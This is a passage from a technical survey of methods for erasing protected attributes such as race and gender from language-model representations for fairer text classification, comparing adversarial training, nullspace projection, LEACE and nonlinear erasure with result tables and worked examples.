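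|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed over half of the recoverable information about race in the sentiment task, but little about gender. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the probe identified race even more often, 59.7% of the time.

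Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Training against five discriminators at once lowered the probe's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but enlarging a single discriminator's hidden layer did not help on that task. In a skewed version of the data, where one racial group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and the other wrote 80% of the negative ones, the probe still reached 60.6% after adversarial training.

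### Why a defeated discriminator proves little

The encoder changes at every step of training, so it can keep the discriminator at chance by changing how the vectors encode race without removing race from them. A probe trained afterwards can learn the pattern because the vectors no longer change. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) suggests the same explanation for results on census data, where adversarial methods may only hide information from the adversary they train against.

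Elazar and Goldberg looked for other reasons that probes could still detect race. Probes reached 58% to 64% accuracy even on the tweets used to train the encoder, so a failure to generalize to new tweets can't be the whole explanation. Rare words probably contribute. Training seldom updates their vectors, and the tweets whose writers' race the probes consistently identified contained rarer words than the tweets on which the probes disagreed.

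The gender and age results are less secure. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up co-authored by Elazar, applied the probes to texts from other sources. After adversarial training, accuracy on gender was 53.7% on held-out PAN16 tweets but only 50.7% and 52.6% on two new sets of tweets. Even without an adversary, accuracy on age fell from 67.9% on PAN16 to about 51% on blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned patterns specific to one sample, which can easily arise by chance among 436 people. They did not test race, for which the corpus has far more authors and the original probe results were generally higher.

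A discriminator can also fail to distinguish a representation that affects decisions from one that does not. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for a simplified case with linear classifiers. In an invented example, each person has a profession feature and a gender feature, and the encoder must reduce them to a single score. The classifier labels everyone with a positive score as a surgeon.

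| | Profession feature | Gender feature | Score without gender | Score with half the gender feature added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Female surgeon | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Other man | −3 | 1 | −3 | −2.5 |
| Other woman | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |

Both scores classify all four people correctly and rank them in the same order. A discriminator that predicts gender from a single threshold on the score can therefore get at most three of the four right with either. But training favours the score that includes gender, because it keeps everyone at least 1.5 from the boundary instead of 1. The harm appears when the classifier scores new people. A surgeon whose profession feature is 0.3 would score 0.8 as a man and −0.2 as a woman, so the classifier would miss only the woman.

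Kumar and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa and measured how much accuracy it lost on people who did not fit the correlation between label and attribute, compared with a model trained on data without that correlation. Adversarial training did not significantly reduce this loss on two Twitter datasets, with gender and race as the attributes. In a test on sentence pairs, with negation words as the attribute, adversarial training made a classifier that had not relied on the attribute begin to do so.

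A probe that predicts the protected attribute better than chance doesn't prove that removal failed, because the task label may itself predict the attribute.

### The Adversarial Scrubber

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues applied adversarial training to BERT in 2021. Their Scrubber is a two-layer network between BERT and the task classifier. Updates to the discriminator alternate with joint updates to BERT, the Scrubber and the task classifier, which reduce the loss

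$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda_1 H + \lambda_2 \delta$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the discriminator's predicted probabilities, which is highest when the discriminator assigns every group the same probability. The δ-loss is essentially the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct group.

The δ-loss and the entropy term can conflict. Suppose there are two groups and the discriminator gives the correct one a probability of 0.5. Lowering this to 0.1 improves the δ-loss, but the discriminator now gives the wrong group a probability of 0.9, so anyone who reverses its predictions can recover the attribute. The entropy term penalises this change because entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues saw the discriminator's predictions flip in this way in practice, so they set $\lambda_2$ to zero on every dataset with two groups and used the δ-loss only on one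 with three.

They also offer a proof that training converges without leaking the attribute. Let $E^*$ and $d^*$ be the encoder (with its Scrubber) and the discriminator at the end of training. Let $E_0$ be an encoder whose output contains no information, such as one that always produces zeros, and $d_0$ the best discriminator for it, which gives the same answer for every text. In terms of the discriminator's loss, the argument is

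$$L_d(E^*, d_0) \ge L_d(E^*, d^*) \ge L_d(E_0, d^*) \ge L_d(E_0, d_0) = L_d(E^*, d_0)$$

The first step holds if $d^*$ is the best discriminator for the final encoder, and the second holds if the final encoder is the worst possible one for $d^*$. The third holds because no discriminator can do better than $d_0$ when there is no information to use. The last two quantities are equal because $d_0$ ignores its input. The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all the losses are equal, and the final discriminator does no better than one that ignores the text. If no classifier of any kind can do better than the final discriminator, no information about the protected attribute remains.

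These assumptions are hard to meet. The proof assumes that the discriminator's loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a false minimum. This holds for a linear discriminator, which misses non-linear patterns. Adding hidden layers can help it find more of them but makes the loss non-convex. The second step is weaker still, because the encoder also has to reduce the task loss. Where gender helps predict occupation, the best compromise may keep some gender information.

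The experiments used tweets, biographies and five dialogue datasets. In the dialogue datasets, the task was to classify sentiment and the protected attribute was the gender of the person being discussed. The DIAL corpus supplied Elazar and Goldberg's race labels. The table gives F1 scores for probes trained on BERT after ordinary fine-tuning and on the Scrubber's output.

| Dataset and attribute | Random guessing | Attribute, ordinary | Attribute, scrubbed | Task, ordinary | Task, scrubbed |
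|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funpedia, gender (3 groups) | 33.3 | 51.0 | 29.8 | 92.8 | 90.2 |
| Wizard, gender | 50 | 67.4 | 54.7 | 85.1 | 93.2 |
| ConvAI2, gender | 50 | 72.8 | 56.0 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| LIGHT, gender | 50 | 75.3 | 52.8 | 91.4 | 92.3 |
| OpenSub, gender | 50 | 70.2 | 40.7 | 97.5 | 96.9 |
| DIAL sentiment, race | 50 | 81.7 | 58.2 | 76.9 | 72.9 |
| PAN16 mention, gender | 50 | 68.6 | 48.6 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
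| PAN16 mention, age | 50 | 59.0 | 50.5 | 89.3 | 89.2 |
| Biographies, gender | 50 | 62.3 | 57.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

The Scrubber made the attribute harder to predict on every dataset, and minimum description length, a measure of how much effort a probe needs, showed the same result. The encoder's own output still revealed more about the attribute than the output of the added layers did, with an F1 of 69.7 for race on DIAL, so the added layers account for about half of the removal there. The biography results are suspect because the F1 for occupation is 99.9, while other studies classify these occupations with about 85% accuracy. This suggests that the text still contained the sentence naming the job.

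### Group gaps after scrubbing

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues did not measure gaps in error rates between groups, and they mention the TPR gap only as a way to detect misuse of their method. Two members of the team measured these gaps a year later in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022). They compared the Scrubber with ordinary BERT and with FaRM, a new method that needs no adversary. FaRM spreads out the vectors within each group while keeping the whole set compact, which forces the groups to overlap. The table gives RMS gaps in percentage points.

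| Task and attribute | Ordinary fine-tuning | Scrubber | FaRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL sentiment, race | 14 | 21 | 14 |
| DIAL mention, race | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| PAN16 mention, gender | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| PAN16 mention, age | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Biographies, gender | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Scrubbing widened the gap by half in the only task that started with a large one, even though race had become much harder to predict from the representation. The comparison has no error margins, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but it gives no evidence of an improvement.

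FaRM's result on the same task is odd in another way, because the probe's F1 for race was only 0.2 points above the baseline, yet the share of tweets the classifier labelled positive differed by 13 points between the races. If the two races are equally common in the test set, guessing race from the predicted sentiment alone would be right 56.5% of the time. The probe would then have failed to detect information about race that the classifier's output contained.

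### Studies in which the gaps shrank

In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) report much better results on the same corpus of tweets. They deliberately skewed the training data, so that 80% of the positive tweets were in African American English and 80% of the negative ones in Standard American English, and tested on balanced data. They froze their encoder, DeepMoji, which other researchers had trained to predict emojis, and trained two layers on top of it.

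Han and colleagues also used several discriminators at once, with a penalty that pushes the discriminators' internal representations to be at right angles to each other. Without it, discriminators that differ only in their random starting weights tend to learn the same thing. The figures are percentages averaged over ten runs.

| | Accuracy | TPR gap | FPR gap | Race, from representation | Race, from output |
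|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6 | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| One discriminator | 74.3 | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Several discriminators | 74.1 | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3 | 63.2 |
| Several diverse discriminators | 74.5 | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5 | 61.1 |

In this experiment, the classifier's output came to depend less on race and the gaps fell sharply, even though a probe could still predict race from the representation almost as well as before. With the Scrubber, race became harder to predict, but the gap grew. How well a probe can predict race is therefore a poor guide to fairness.

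Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *fairBERTs*, also trained on skewed data and tested on balanced data. Their method adds a correction to BERT's summary vector. A small network, the generator, computes the correction from all the token vectors and is trained against a discriminator that predicts gender from the corrected vector. The training data also includes copies of the texts with the gender words swapped. One task was to detect toxic comments that mention men or women. In the training data, 87% of the toxic comments were about women, compared with 16% of the harmless ones.

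| | BERT accuracy | BERT TPR gap | RoBERTa accuracy | RoBERTa TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93.3% | 8.2 | 92.0% | 10.8 |
| Gender words masked in training and testing | 89.1% | 3.2 | 89.4% | 2.6 |
| fairBERTs without swapped copies | 92.9% | 2.2 | 92.7% | 1.6 |
| fairBERTs | 90.7% | 0.8 | 90.9% | 0.6 |

The adversarial part produces most of the improvement and barely reduces accuracy, while masking the words, a form of text scrubbing, reduces it by three to four points. The order of the last two rows is uncertain, because with 500 toxic comments about each gender, a perfectly fair classifier that caught 90% of them would typically show a gap of about 1.5 points by chance. Li and colleagues checked the removal of gender only by looking at two-dimensional plots, in which the genders overlap after the correction. They did not train a new probe to test whether gender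 was still recoverable.

Neither study reports sufficiency or precision gaps, and their balanced test sets would hide the conflict between separation and sufficiency.

The make-up of the training data also affects how well adversarial training works. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (2017) found it much more effective when the discriminator was trained on equal numbers from each group. Equal numbers were not enough for hate speech detection in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, where Iftimie and Zinn (2020) trained RoBERTa on tweets in African American and white-aligned English. Their first data set had equal numbers of tweets in each dialect, but a higher proportion of the African American tweets were abusive. Adversarial training cut the discriminator's accuracy from 83% to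 below 35% in most cases, yet the model still wrongly labelled about 9% of African American tweets abusive, compared with about 4% of white-aligned ones.

When both dialects had the same mix of labels, the gap in recognising normal tweets narrowed from 20 points to 14 or 15, depending on the adversarial method. Part of this came from the model wrongly flagging more white-aligned tweets, which does little for the people the original model disadvantaged.

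### Instability and accuracy

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), an early paper on the method, calls it "hard to get right and often touchy", because the wrong settings make training diverge quickly. When Elazar and Goldberg raised $\lambda$ to 5, their sentiment classifier did no better than random guessing, and with ten discriminators they could not train the main task at all. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation of the TPR gap across runs was 3.8 points with one discriminator and 0.3 with ordinary training. Diverse discriminators halved this variation. Increasing $\lambda$ beyond about 16 made the model more biased.

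Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Accuracy fell by up to 2.7 points in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, and the Scrubber's F1 fell by 4 points on DIAL sentiment but little elsewhere. In Han and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose by almost 3 points because race was linked to sentiment only in the training data, so relying on it led to mistakes. Jones and colleagues' theory allows for such gains when training and test data differ.

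### Removal without an adversary or attribute labels

Developers often have no record of their users' race or gender. Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2024), in *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization*, avoid both the labels and the discriminator by pulling every representation towards the average for its task label. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_r + L_c$$

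$L_r$ is the sum of the distances between each representation and its class average, and $L_c$ is the classification loss on those averages. If the distances fell to zero, all surgeons would have the same representation, and a classifier could not use it to tell male surgeons from female ones. In that limit, the method therefore produces class-conditional invariance, which implies separation.

Masoudian and colleagues compared it with adversarial training, using small trainable modules called adapters inside a frozen BERT or RoBERTa. They had already deleted explicit signs of the attribute from the texts. The table shows the probes' balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%, with task accuracy in brackets.

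| Model and dataset | No removal | Adversarial | Low variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, biographies, gender | 67.0 (84.3) | 61.9 (84.2) | 59.2 (84.0) |
| BERT, hate speech, dialect | 93.3 (80.0) | 75.6 (79.8) | 66.7 (81.7) |
| BERT, PAN16, gender | 70.7 (92.4) | 54.2 (92.2) | 54.4 (91.3) |
| RoBERTa, biographies, gender | 67.3 (84.3) | 62.9 (84.0) | 55.6 (83.8) |
| RoBERTa, hate speech, dialect | 94.0 (80.0) | 79.7 (80.0) | 77.3 (81.5) |
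| RoBERTa, PAN16, gender | 62.8 (98.2) | 53.7 (98.1) | 51.1 (97.7) |

The method without labels matched or beat the adversary in removing the attribute, and it lowered task accuracy by at most about one point. Masoudian and colleagues do not report error rates by group, so the method's effect on fairness is unknown. Pulling training biographies towards their class average doesn't ensure that a new biography lands near the right average. If female surgeons' biographies land near the physician average more often than male surgeons' do, the TPR gap remains.

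*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) uses the text of people's own profiles in place of attribute labels, and removes the related information by projecting the representation instead of training against an adversary.

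## Experiments that project the attribute out of the representation

Projection avoids the instability of adversarial training by leaving the encoder unchanged. It multiplies each vector the encoder produces by a fixed matrix, chosen so that the result contains less information about the attribute.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It starts by training a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the representations. With two groups, the classifier has a weight vector $w$ and decides according to $w \cdot x$. Its nullspace is the set of vectors for which $w \cdot x = 0$, and the matrix

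$$P = I - \frac{w w^\top}{w^\top w}$$

moves every vector to the nearest point in that set. The classifier then gives everyone the same score. Other directions may still reveal the attribute, so INLP trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, projects again, and repeats until no linear classifier beats guessing the larger group.

Suppose an encoder describes each person with only two numbers, and eight people have the vectors in the first row below. A least-squares classifier trained on them has weights proportional to $(1, 2)$, which gives

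$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 2), (4, 0), (0, 2), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, −2), (−4, 0), (−4, −2) |
| After one projection | (2.4, −1.2), (3.2, −1.6), (−0.8, 0.4), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0.8, −0.4), (−3.2, 1.6), (−2.4, 1.2) |
| After two projections | all (0, 0) | all (0, 0) |

Before any projection, a linear classifier can correctly predict the gender of seven of the eight people. The first projection puts all the points on a single line, where the best threshold still gets six right. The second projection removes that line, along with all the other information in the vectors.

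BERT's representations have 768 dimensions and each round of INLP removes at most one, so it can run for many rounds. But *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that repeated projections shrink the vectors, eventually to zero, and proposes projecting with the gradients of nonlinear classifiers instead.

Ravfogel and colleagues made two additions to INLP for fair classification. They retrained the classification layer on the projected vectors, since the old layer may rely on directions that the projection removed. They also trained each round's gender classifier on biographies from a single, randomly chosen occupation, which moves INLP towards class-conditional invariance. Without this step, gender could be unpredictable in the dataset as a whole but still easy to predict among nurses.

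The INLP experiments on the biographies used three kinds of input: word counts, fastText vectors and the output of a frozen BERT. The pronouns and names stayed in the text. The RMS gaps are in percentage points, and the last two columns give the correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women.

| Input | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | RMS gap before | RMS gap after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
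|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 20.3 | 12.4 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| fastText | 78.1% | 73.0% | 18.4 | 8.9 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Frozen BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 18.4 | 9.5 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

With BERT, INLP nearly halved the gap but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. Both changes are larger than those text scrubbing produced in any of the biography studies. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns, for example, a correlation of 0.71 remained for word vectors. INLP used 300 rounds on BERT, so it may have removed up to 300 of the 768 dimensions, and some of what it removed must have helped predict occupations.

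INLP hides the attribute only from linear classifiers. In a test on word vectors, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Ravfogel and colleagues state this limit and add that INLP is not designed to guarantee any particular fairness metric.

### Why equal averages defeat a linear classifier

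INLP takes many rounds because each round removes the direction the classifier uses, which is generally not the direction in which the groups' averages differ. In the example, the women's average is $(2, 1)$ and the men's is $(-2, -1)$, so the averages differ by $(4, 2)$, but the classifier's weights point along $(1, 2)$ because the first number varies more within each gender and the classifier relies on it less. Removing the $(1, 2)$ direction therefore leaves a difference between the averages that the next classifier can use.

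Making the averages equal solves this in one step. With two groups, the covariance between the representation and the attribute is a multiple of the difference between the group averages, so it is zero exactly when they are equal. Consider any linear classifier with score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, trained with a convex loss $\ell$ such as the usual cross-entropy. For a convex loss, the average loss in a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. If the groups have the same average vector, they also have the same average score, $\bar s$, and

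$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(s(X), A)] \;\ge\; \sum_a P(A = a)\, \ell(\bar s, a)$$

The right-hand side is the loss from giving everyone the score $\bar s$, so no linear classifier can have a lower loss than one that ignores the vectors. A representation with this property is called linearly guarded.

LEACE makes the covariance zero while changing the vectors as little as possible on average. Its formula is

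$$x' = x - \Sigma^{1/2} Q\, \Sigma^{-1/2} (x - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the representations. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. The matrix $Q$ picks out the part of the rescaled vector that covaries with the attribute, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the rescaling before the subtraction. With two groups, $Q$ picks out a single direction, and the formula simplifies to

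$$x' = x - \delta\, \frac{v \cdot (x - \mu)}{v \cdot \delta}, \qquad v = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the group averages. In the example, $v$ is proportional to the classifier's weights, $(1, 2)$. LEACE uses that direction to measure how strongly a vector signals gender, but makes the correction along $(4, 2)$. The women's vectors become (0, 0), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (0, 0), and the men's become the same four points. Gender has gone, but one dimension of other information survives. The average squared distance moved is 7.5, compared with 10 for two rounds of INLP.

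In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues also derive a smaller edit for cases where everyone's attribute is known. It adds the same vector to everyone in a group so that the group's average matches the overall average. In the example, this subtracts $(2, 1)$ from every woman's vector and adds it to every man's, which moves the vectors an average squared distance of 5. But the system would then need to know each person's gender to make a prediction.

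*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) supports using a single projection. On word vectors, one projection based on the group averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the similarities between words less. INLP did better on one test of stereotyped word associations, so the extra rounds had some effect, but most of INLP's effects came after gender was already hidden from linear classifiers.

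Newer variants of LEACE are also designed to preserve task information. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes SPLINCE, which also requires the covariance between the representation and the task label to stay the same. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes global guarding, which LEACE provides, from guarding within each value of the task label, which resembles Ravfogel and colleagues' occupation-by-occupation version of INLP.

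### What linear guarding leaves behind

Suppose the representation is a single number, which is −1 for half of the women, 1 for the other half and 0 for every man. The average is 0 for both women and men, so LEACE would change nothing, and a logistic regression trained to predict gender would learn nothing. Yet if there are as many women as men, the rule "above 0.5 means a woman" is right 75% of the time. The proof concerns the loss that classifiers minimise in training, so a threshold chosen for accuracy can still do better than chance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about AUROC.

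In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2023) show that the output of a log-linear classifier with more than two classes can completely reveal the erased attribute. Such a classifier applies a softmax to linear scores, as an ordinary classification layer does. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, nobody can recover the attribute from the output when there are only two classes.

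For example, suppose a classifier on the single-number representation scores nurse as $-x$, surgeon as 0.5 and dentist as $x$, all linear in $x$. It labels the women at −1 nurses, the women at 1 dentists and every man a surgeon, so its predictions reveal everyone's gender. If the dentists are some of the men and some of the women at 1, it labels all the female dentists correctly and none of the male ones. The TPR gap for dentists is then 100 points, even though the representation is linearly guarded. Occupation classifiers for the biographies have 28 classes, so linear guarding cannot by itself guarantee equal TPRs.

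The layers after the edit can also expose the attribute. Squaring the number in the example gives 1 for every woman and 0 for every man, and a network's nonlinear layers can compute something similar. Concept scrubbing addresses this by editing the vectors at one layer, passing them to the next, and computing a new LEACE map for the vectors that come out. Each layer then receives linearly guarded input. The last layer's output is still only linearly guarded, so the problem with multiclass classifiers remains.

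### Matching whole distributions

Nonlinear erasure aims to make the groups' entire distributions match. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this with a projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions, $r$. They learn the projection by minimising the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the projected vectors of the two groups:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)]$$

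Here $x$ and $x'$ are vectors from one group, $y$ and $y'$ are vectors from the other, and $k$ is a similarity score that falls as two vectors move apart. If the groups have the same distribution, members of different groups are as similar on average as members of the same group, and the expression is zero. With the Gaussian similarity that Saillenfest and Lemberger use, it is zero only when the distributions are the same.

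Their best version applies LEACE first, because matching distributions by MMD struggled to remove strong linear signals. They tested it on biographies, with a frozen BERT and a small neural network as the occupation classifier. They compared it with FaRM, the rate-distortion method described earlier, and KRaM, a later version of FaRM. The independence gap is calculated by taking the difference between the shares of women and men predicted to have each occupation, then adding up these differences.

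| Method | Accuracy | RMS gap | Correlation with share of women | Independence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 15.6 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Density matching, 350 dimensions kept | 72.7% | 10.4 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Density matching, 250 dimensions kept | 70.1% | 10.6 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 8.2 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| FaRM | 55.6% | 7.3 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| KRaM | 51.4% | 6.5 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

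With 50 dimensions left, a neural network could predict gender correctly only 54.1% of the time, barely above the 53.5% from always guessing "man". But going from 250 dimensions to 50 lowered the occupation classifier's accuracy by 16 points and narrowed the RMS gap by only 2.4 points. Some of that narrowing may be unrelated to fairness, since professors make up about 30% of the biographies and a classifier that labelled everyone a professor would have no TPR gap.

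INLP's results on a frozen BERT look better than those of density matching. INLP reduced the RMS gap by 48% and accuracy by 5.7 points, whereas density matching with 350 dimensions reduced them by 33% and 6.8 points. The comparison is rough because the studies used different classifiers. INLP probably did better because it identifies gender within each occupation, while density matching is designed to make all women's biographies look like all men's, which conflicts with predicting occupations that have different shares of women. However, density matching protects against nonlinear classifiers, which INLP does not address.

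### Obliviator

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) replaces the projection with a small neural network. LEACE removes the covariance between the attribute and the numbers in the representation, whereas Obliviator tries to remove the covariance between the attribute and every smooth function of those numbers. It measures the remaining covariance with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), the sum of the squared covariances over a large family of functions. For a rich enough family, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent.

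Each round has two steps:

1. Train the network to lower the HSIC between its output and the attribute, while keeping the output dependent on the original vectors, the vectors from the previous round and, if they are available, the task labels.
2. Choose functions of the output that have no covariance with the attribute but covary strongly with the information to be kept. Their values are the input to the next round.

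The second step is there because a single round of training removed useful information along with the attribute and then stalled before complete erasure.

On biographies encoded by a frozen BERT, Obliviator lowered the RMS gap in true positive rate (TPR) from 15.7 to 4.6 points. With a frozen 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the gap fell from 15.2 to 6.6 points. The printed formula for the gap omits the second group's TPR. This must be a misprint, because the formula would then measure only one group's TPR, which is typically much larger than 0.157.

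Akbari and colleagues do not report accuracy alongside these gaps, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from a weaker classifier. In their measurements of independence, the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to have an occupation, averaged over occupations, fell only from 2.0 to 1.5 points with BERT. It would have been close to zero if the representation had contained no information about gender. The erasure that produced the 4.6-point gap was therefore incomplete, and the classifier probably still recognised many occupations.

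### A conditional autoencoder

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, published a simpler method in October 2026. An encoder network $e$ turns the representation $x$ into a code $z$, and a decoder $d$ tries to reconstruct $x$ from the code and the attribute $c$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - d(e(x), c)\rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{HSIC}(e(x), c)$$

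The decoder receives the person's gender separately, so the code does not need to contain it. The reconstruction term keeps everything else in the code, and the HSIC term removes gender. The classifier then uses the code alone. Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the attribute, the code retains as much information about the original vector as any code independent of the attribute could. The proof assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the attribute, which is false for biographies because occupation and gender are related. In simulations where the attribute and the other content overlapped, the method still removed the attribute but also lost the overlapping content, and the loss grew with the overlap.

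The table compares occupation accuracy with frozen encoders at similar levels of erasure. Always guessing "man" would be right 53.7% of the time. The ranges for Obliviator cover versions trained with and without occupation labels, while the autoencoder never uses these labels.

| Encoder | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy, autoencoder | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
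| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

Occupation accuracy with BERT was 80.5% before erasure. Near-complete erasure lowered it by about 6 points with the autoencoder and by 20 or more with Obliviator. Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for each method, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic. Erasure was also not quite complete. On two sets of tweets, a statistical test detected no dependence between race and the codes in samples of 1,000 tweets, but it did detect dependence in at least half of the samples of 5,000.

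For the biographies, they report TPR gaps only for a related use of the decoder. They encoded women's representations, decoded them as if they were men's, and passed the results to an unchanged occupation classifier. With BERT, the RMS gap was 10.5 points and accuracy was 78.2%. Shifting the women's vectors by the difference between the group averages gave a gap of 10.9 points and the same accuracy, so the nonlinear method had almost no advantage over a linear shift when the classifier was unchanged.

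### How the cost depends on the correlation

Akbari and colleagues varied the relationship between race and sentiment in tweets encoded by a frozen DeepMoji. In the 50% split, African American English and Standard American English each account for half of the happy tweets and half of the sad ones. In the 80% split, African American English accounts for 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones. The researchers ran Obliviator without sentiment labels and stopped at several levels of accuracy in predicting race, where 50% is chance.

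| Split | Sentiment accuracy, no erasure | With race at 65% | With race at 55% | RMS gap, no erasure | With race at 65% | With race at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4 | 74.8 | 74.5 | 13.6 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| 60% | 75.6 | 72.9 | 69.6 | 24.1 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 68.8 | 62.8 | 32.1 | 12.5 | 9.2 |
| 80% | 72.4 | 64.1 | 57.8 | 38.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Reducing race accuracy to 55% cost less than a point of sentiment accuracy on the 50% split and almost 15 points on the 80% split. The reason is that sentiment itself reveals race in the skewed data. Suppose a classifier recognises sentiment with accuracy $a$ for both races. On the 80% split, someone who guesses race from its predictions will be right with probability

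$$0.8a + 0.2(1 - a)$$

To keep this at 55%, $a$ can be at most 58.3%, very close to the measured 57.8%. The same calculation for the 70% split gives 62.5%, and the measured figure is 62.8%. Both calculations assume that the race probe was tested on equally skewed tweets. If it was, Obliviator lost about as much sentiment information as the target required, and a better method could keep little more of it without treating the races differently.

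The last stage of erasure also improved fairness little. On the 80% split, reducing race accuracy from 65% to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy by over 6 points and left the RMS gap at 9.2. On the 60% split, the gap grew slightly. The last stage clearly narrowed the gap only on the 70% split. A developer who wants equal TPRs may therefore do better to stop early than to continue until probes fail.

Ravfogel and colleagues had found the same pattern with INLP. On a balanced dataset, it lowered sentiment accuracy from 76% to 75% and the TPR gap from 19 to 16 points. With an 80% skew, accuracy fell from 84% to 67% and the gap from 45 to 15 points. Before erasure, accuracy rose with the skew in their experiment but fell in Akbari and colleagues', so Ravfogel and colleagues' test tweets were probably as skewed as their training tweets. Relying on race improves accuracy on such a test, and losing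 that advantage explains part of the 17-point fall. But accuracy ended well below the 75% that INLP left on balanced data, so INLP must have removed information about sentiment too.

### Erasure after fine-tuning

Most of these results come from encoders that were not fine-tuned for the task. Fine-tuning makes the task label more prominent in the representation, which can make erasure easier or much more damaging, depending on how closely the label correlates with the attribute.

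Akbari and colleagues also applied Obliviator to a fine-tuned BERT. At one stage of erasure, gender accuracy on the biographies had fallen to about 60%, while occupation accuracy was still about 85%. The 85% may be too high, because they used the same version of the biographies as Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, in which the text probably still named the occupation. On fine-tuned representations, earlier methods left gender or race accuracy 12 to 14 points above chance, while Obliviator brought it close to chance. Akbari and colleagues do not report TPR gaps for the fine-tuned biographies.

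LEACE had a much worse effect in Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues' *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models* (2024). They trained BERT with a three-layer classifier on top to distinguish nurses from surgeons, then applied LEACE without retraining anything. They report fairness on their own scale, converted here to RMS gaps in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy | RMS gap |
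|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 13.6 |
| LEACE on the last hidden layer | 60.5% | 10.2 |
| LEACE on every layer of the classifier | 64.0% | 32.1 |
| LEACE on every layer, selected predictions only | 93.2% | 4.7 |
| Adversarial training | 94.8% | 4.0 |
| Rebalanced training data | 95.2% | 5.9 |

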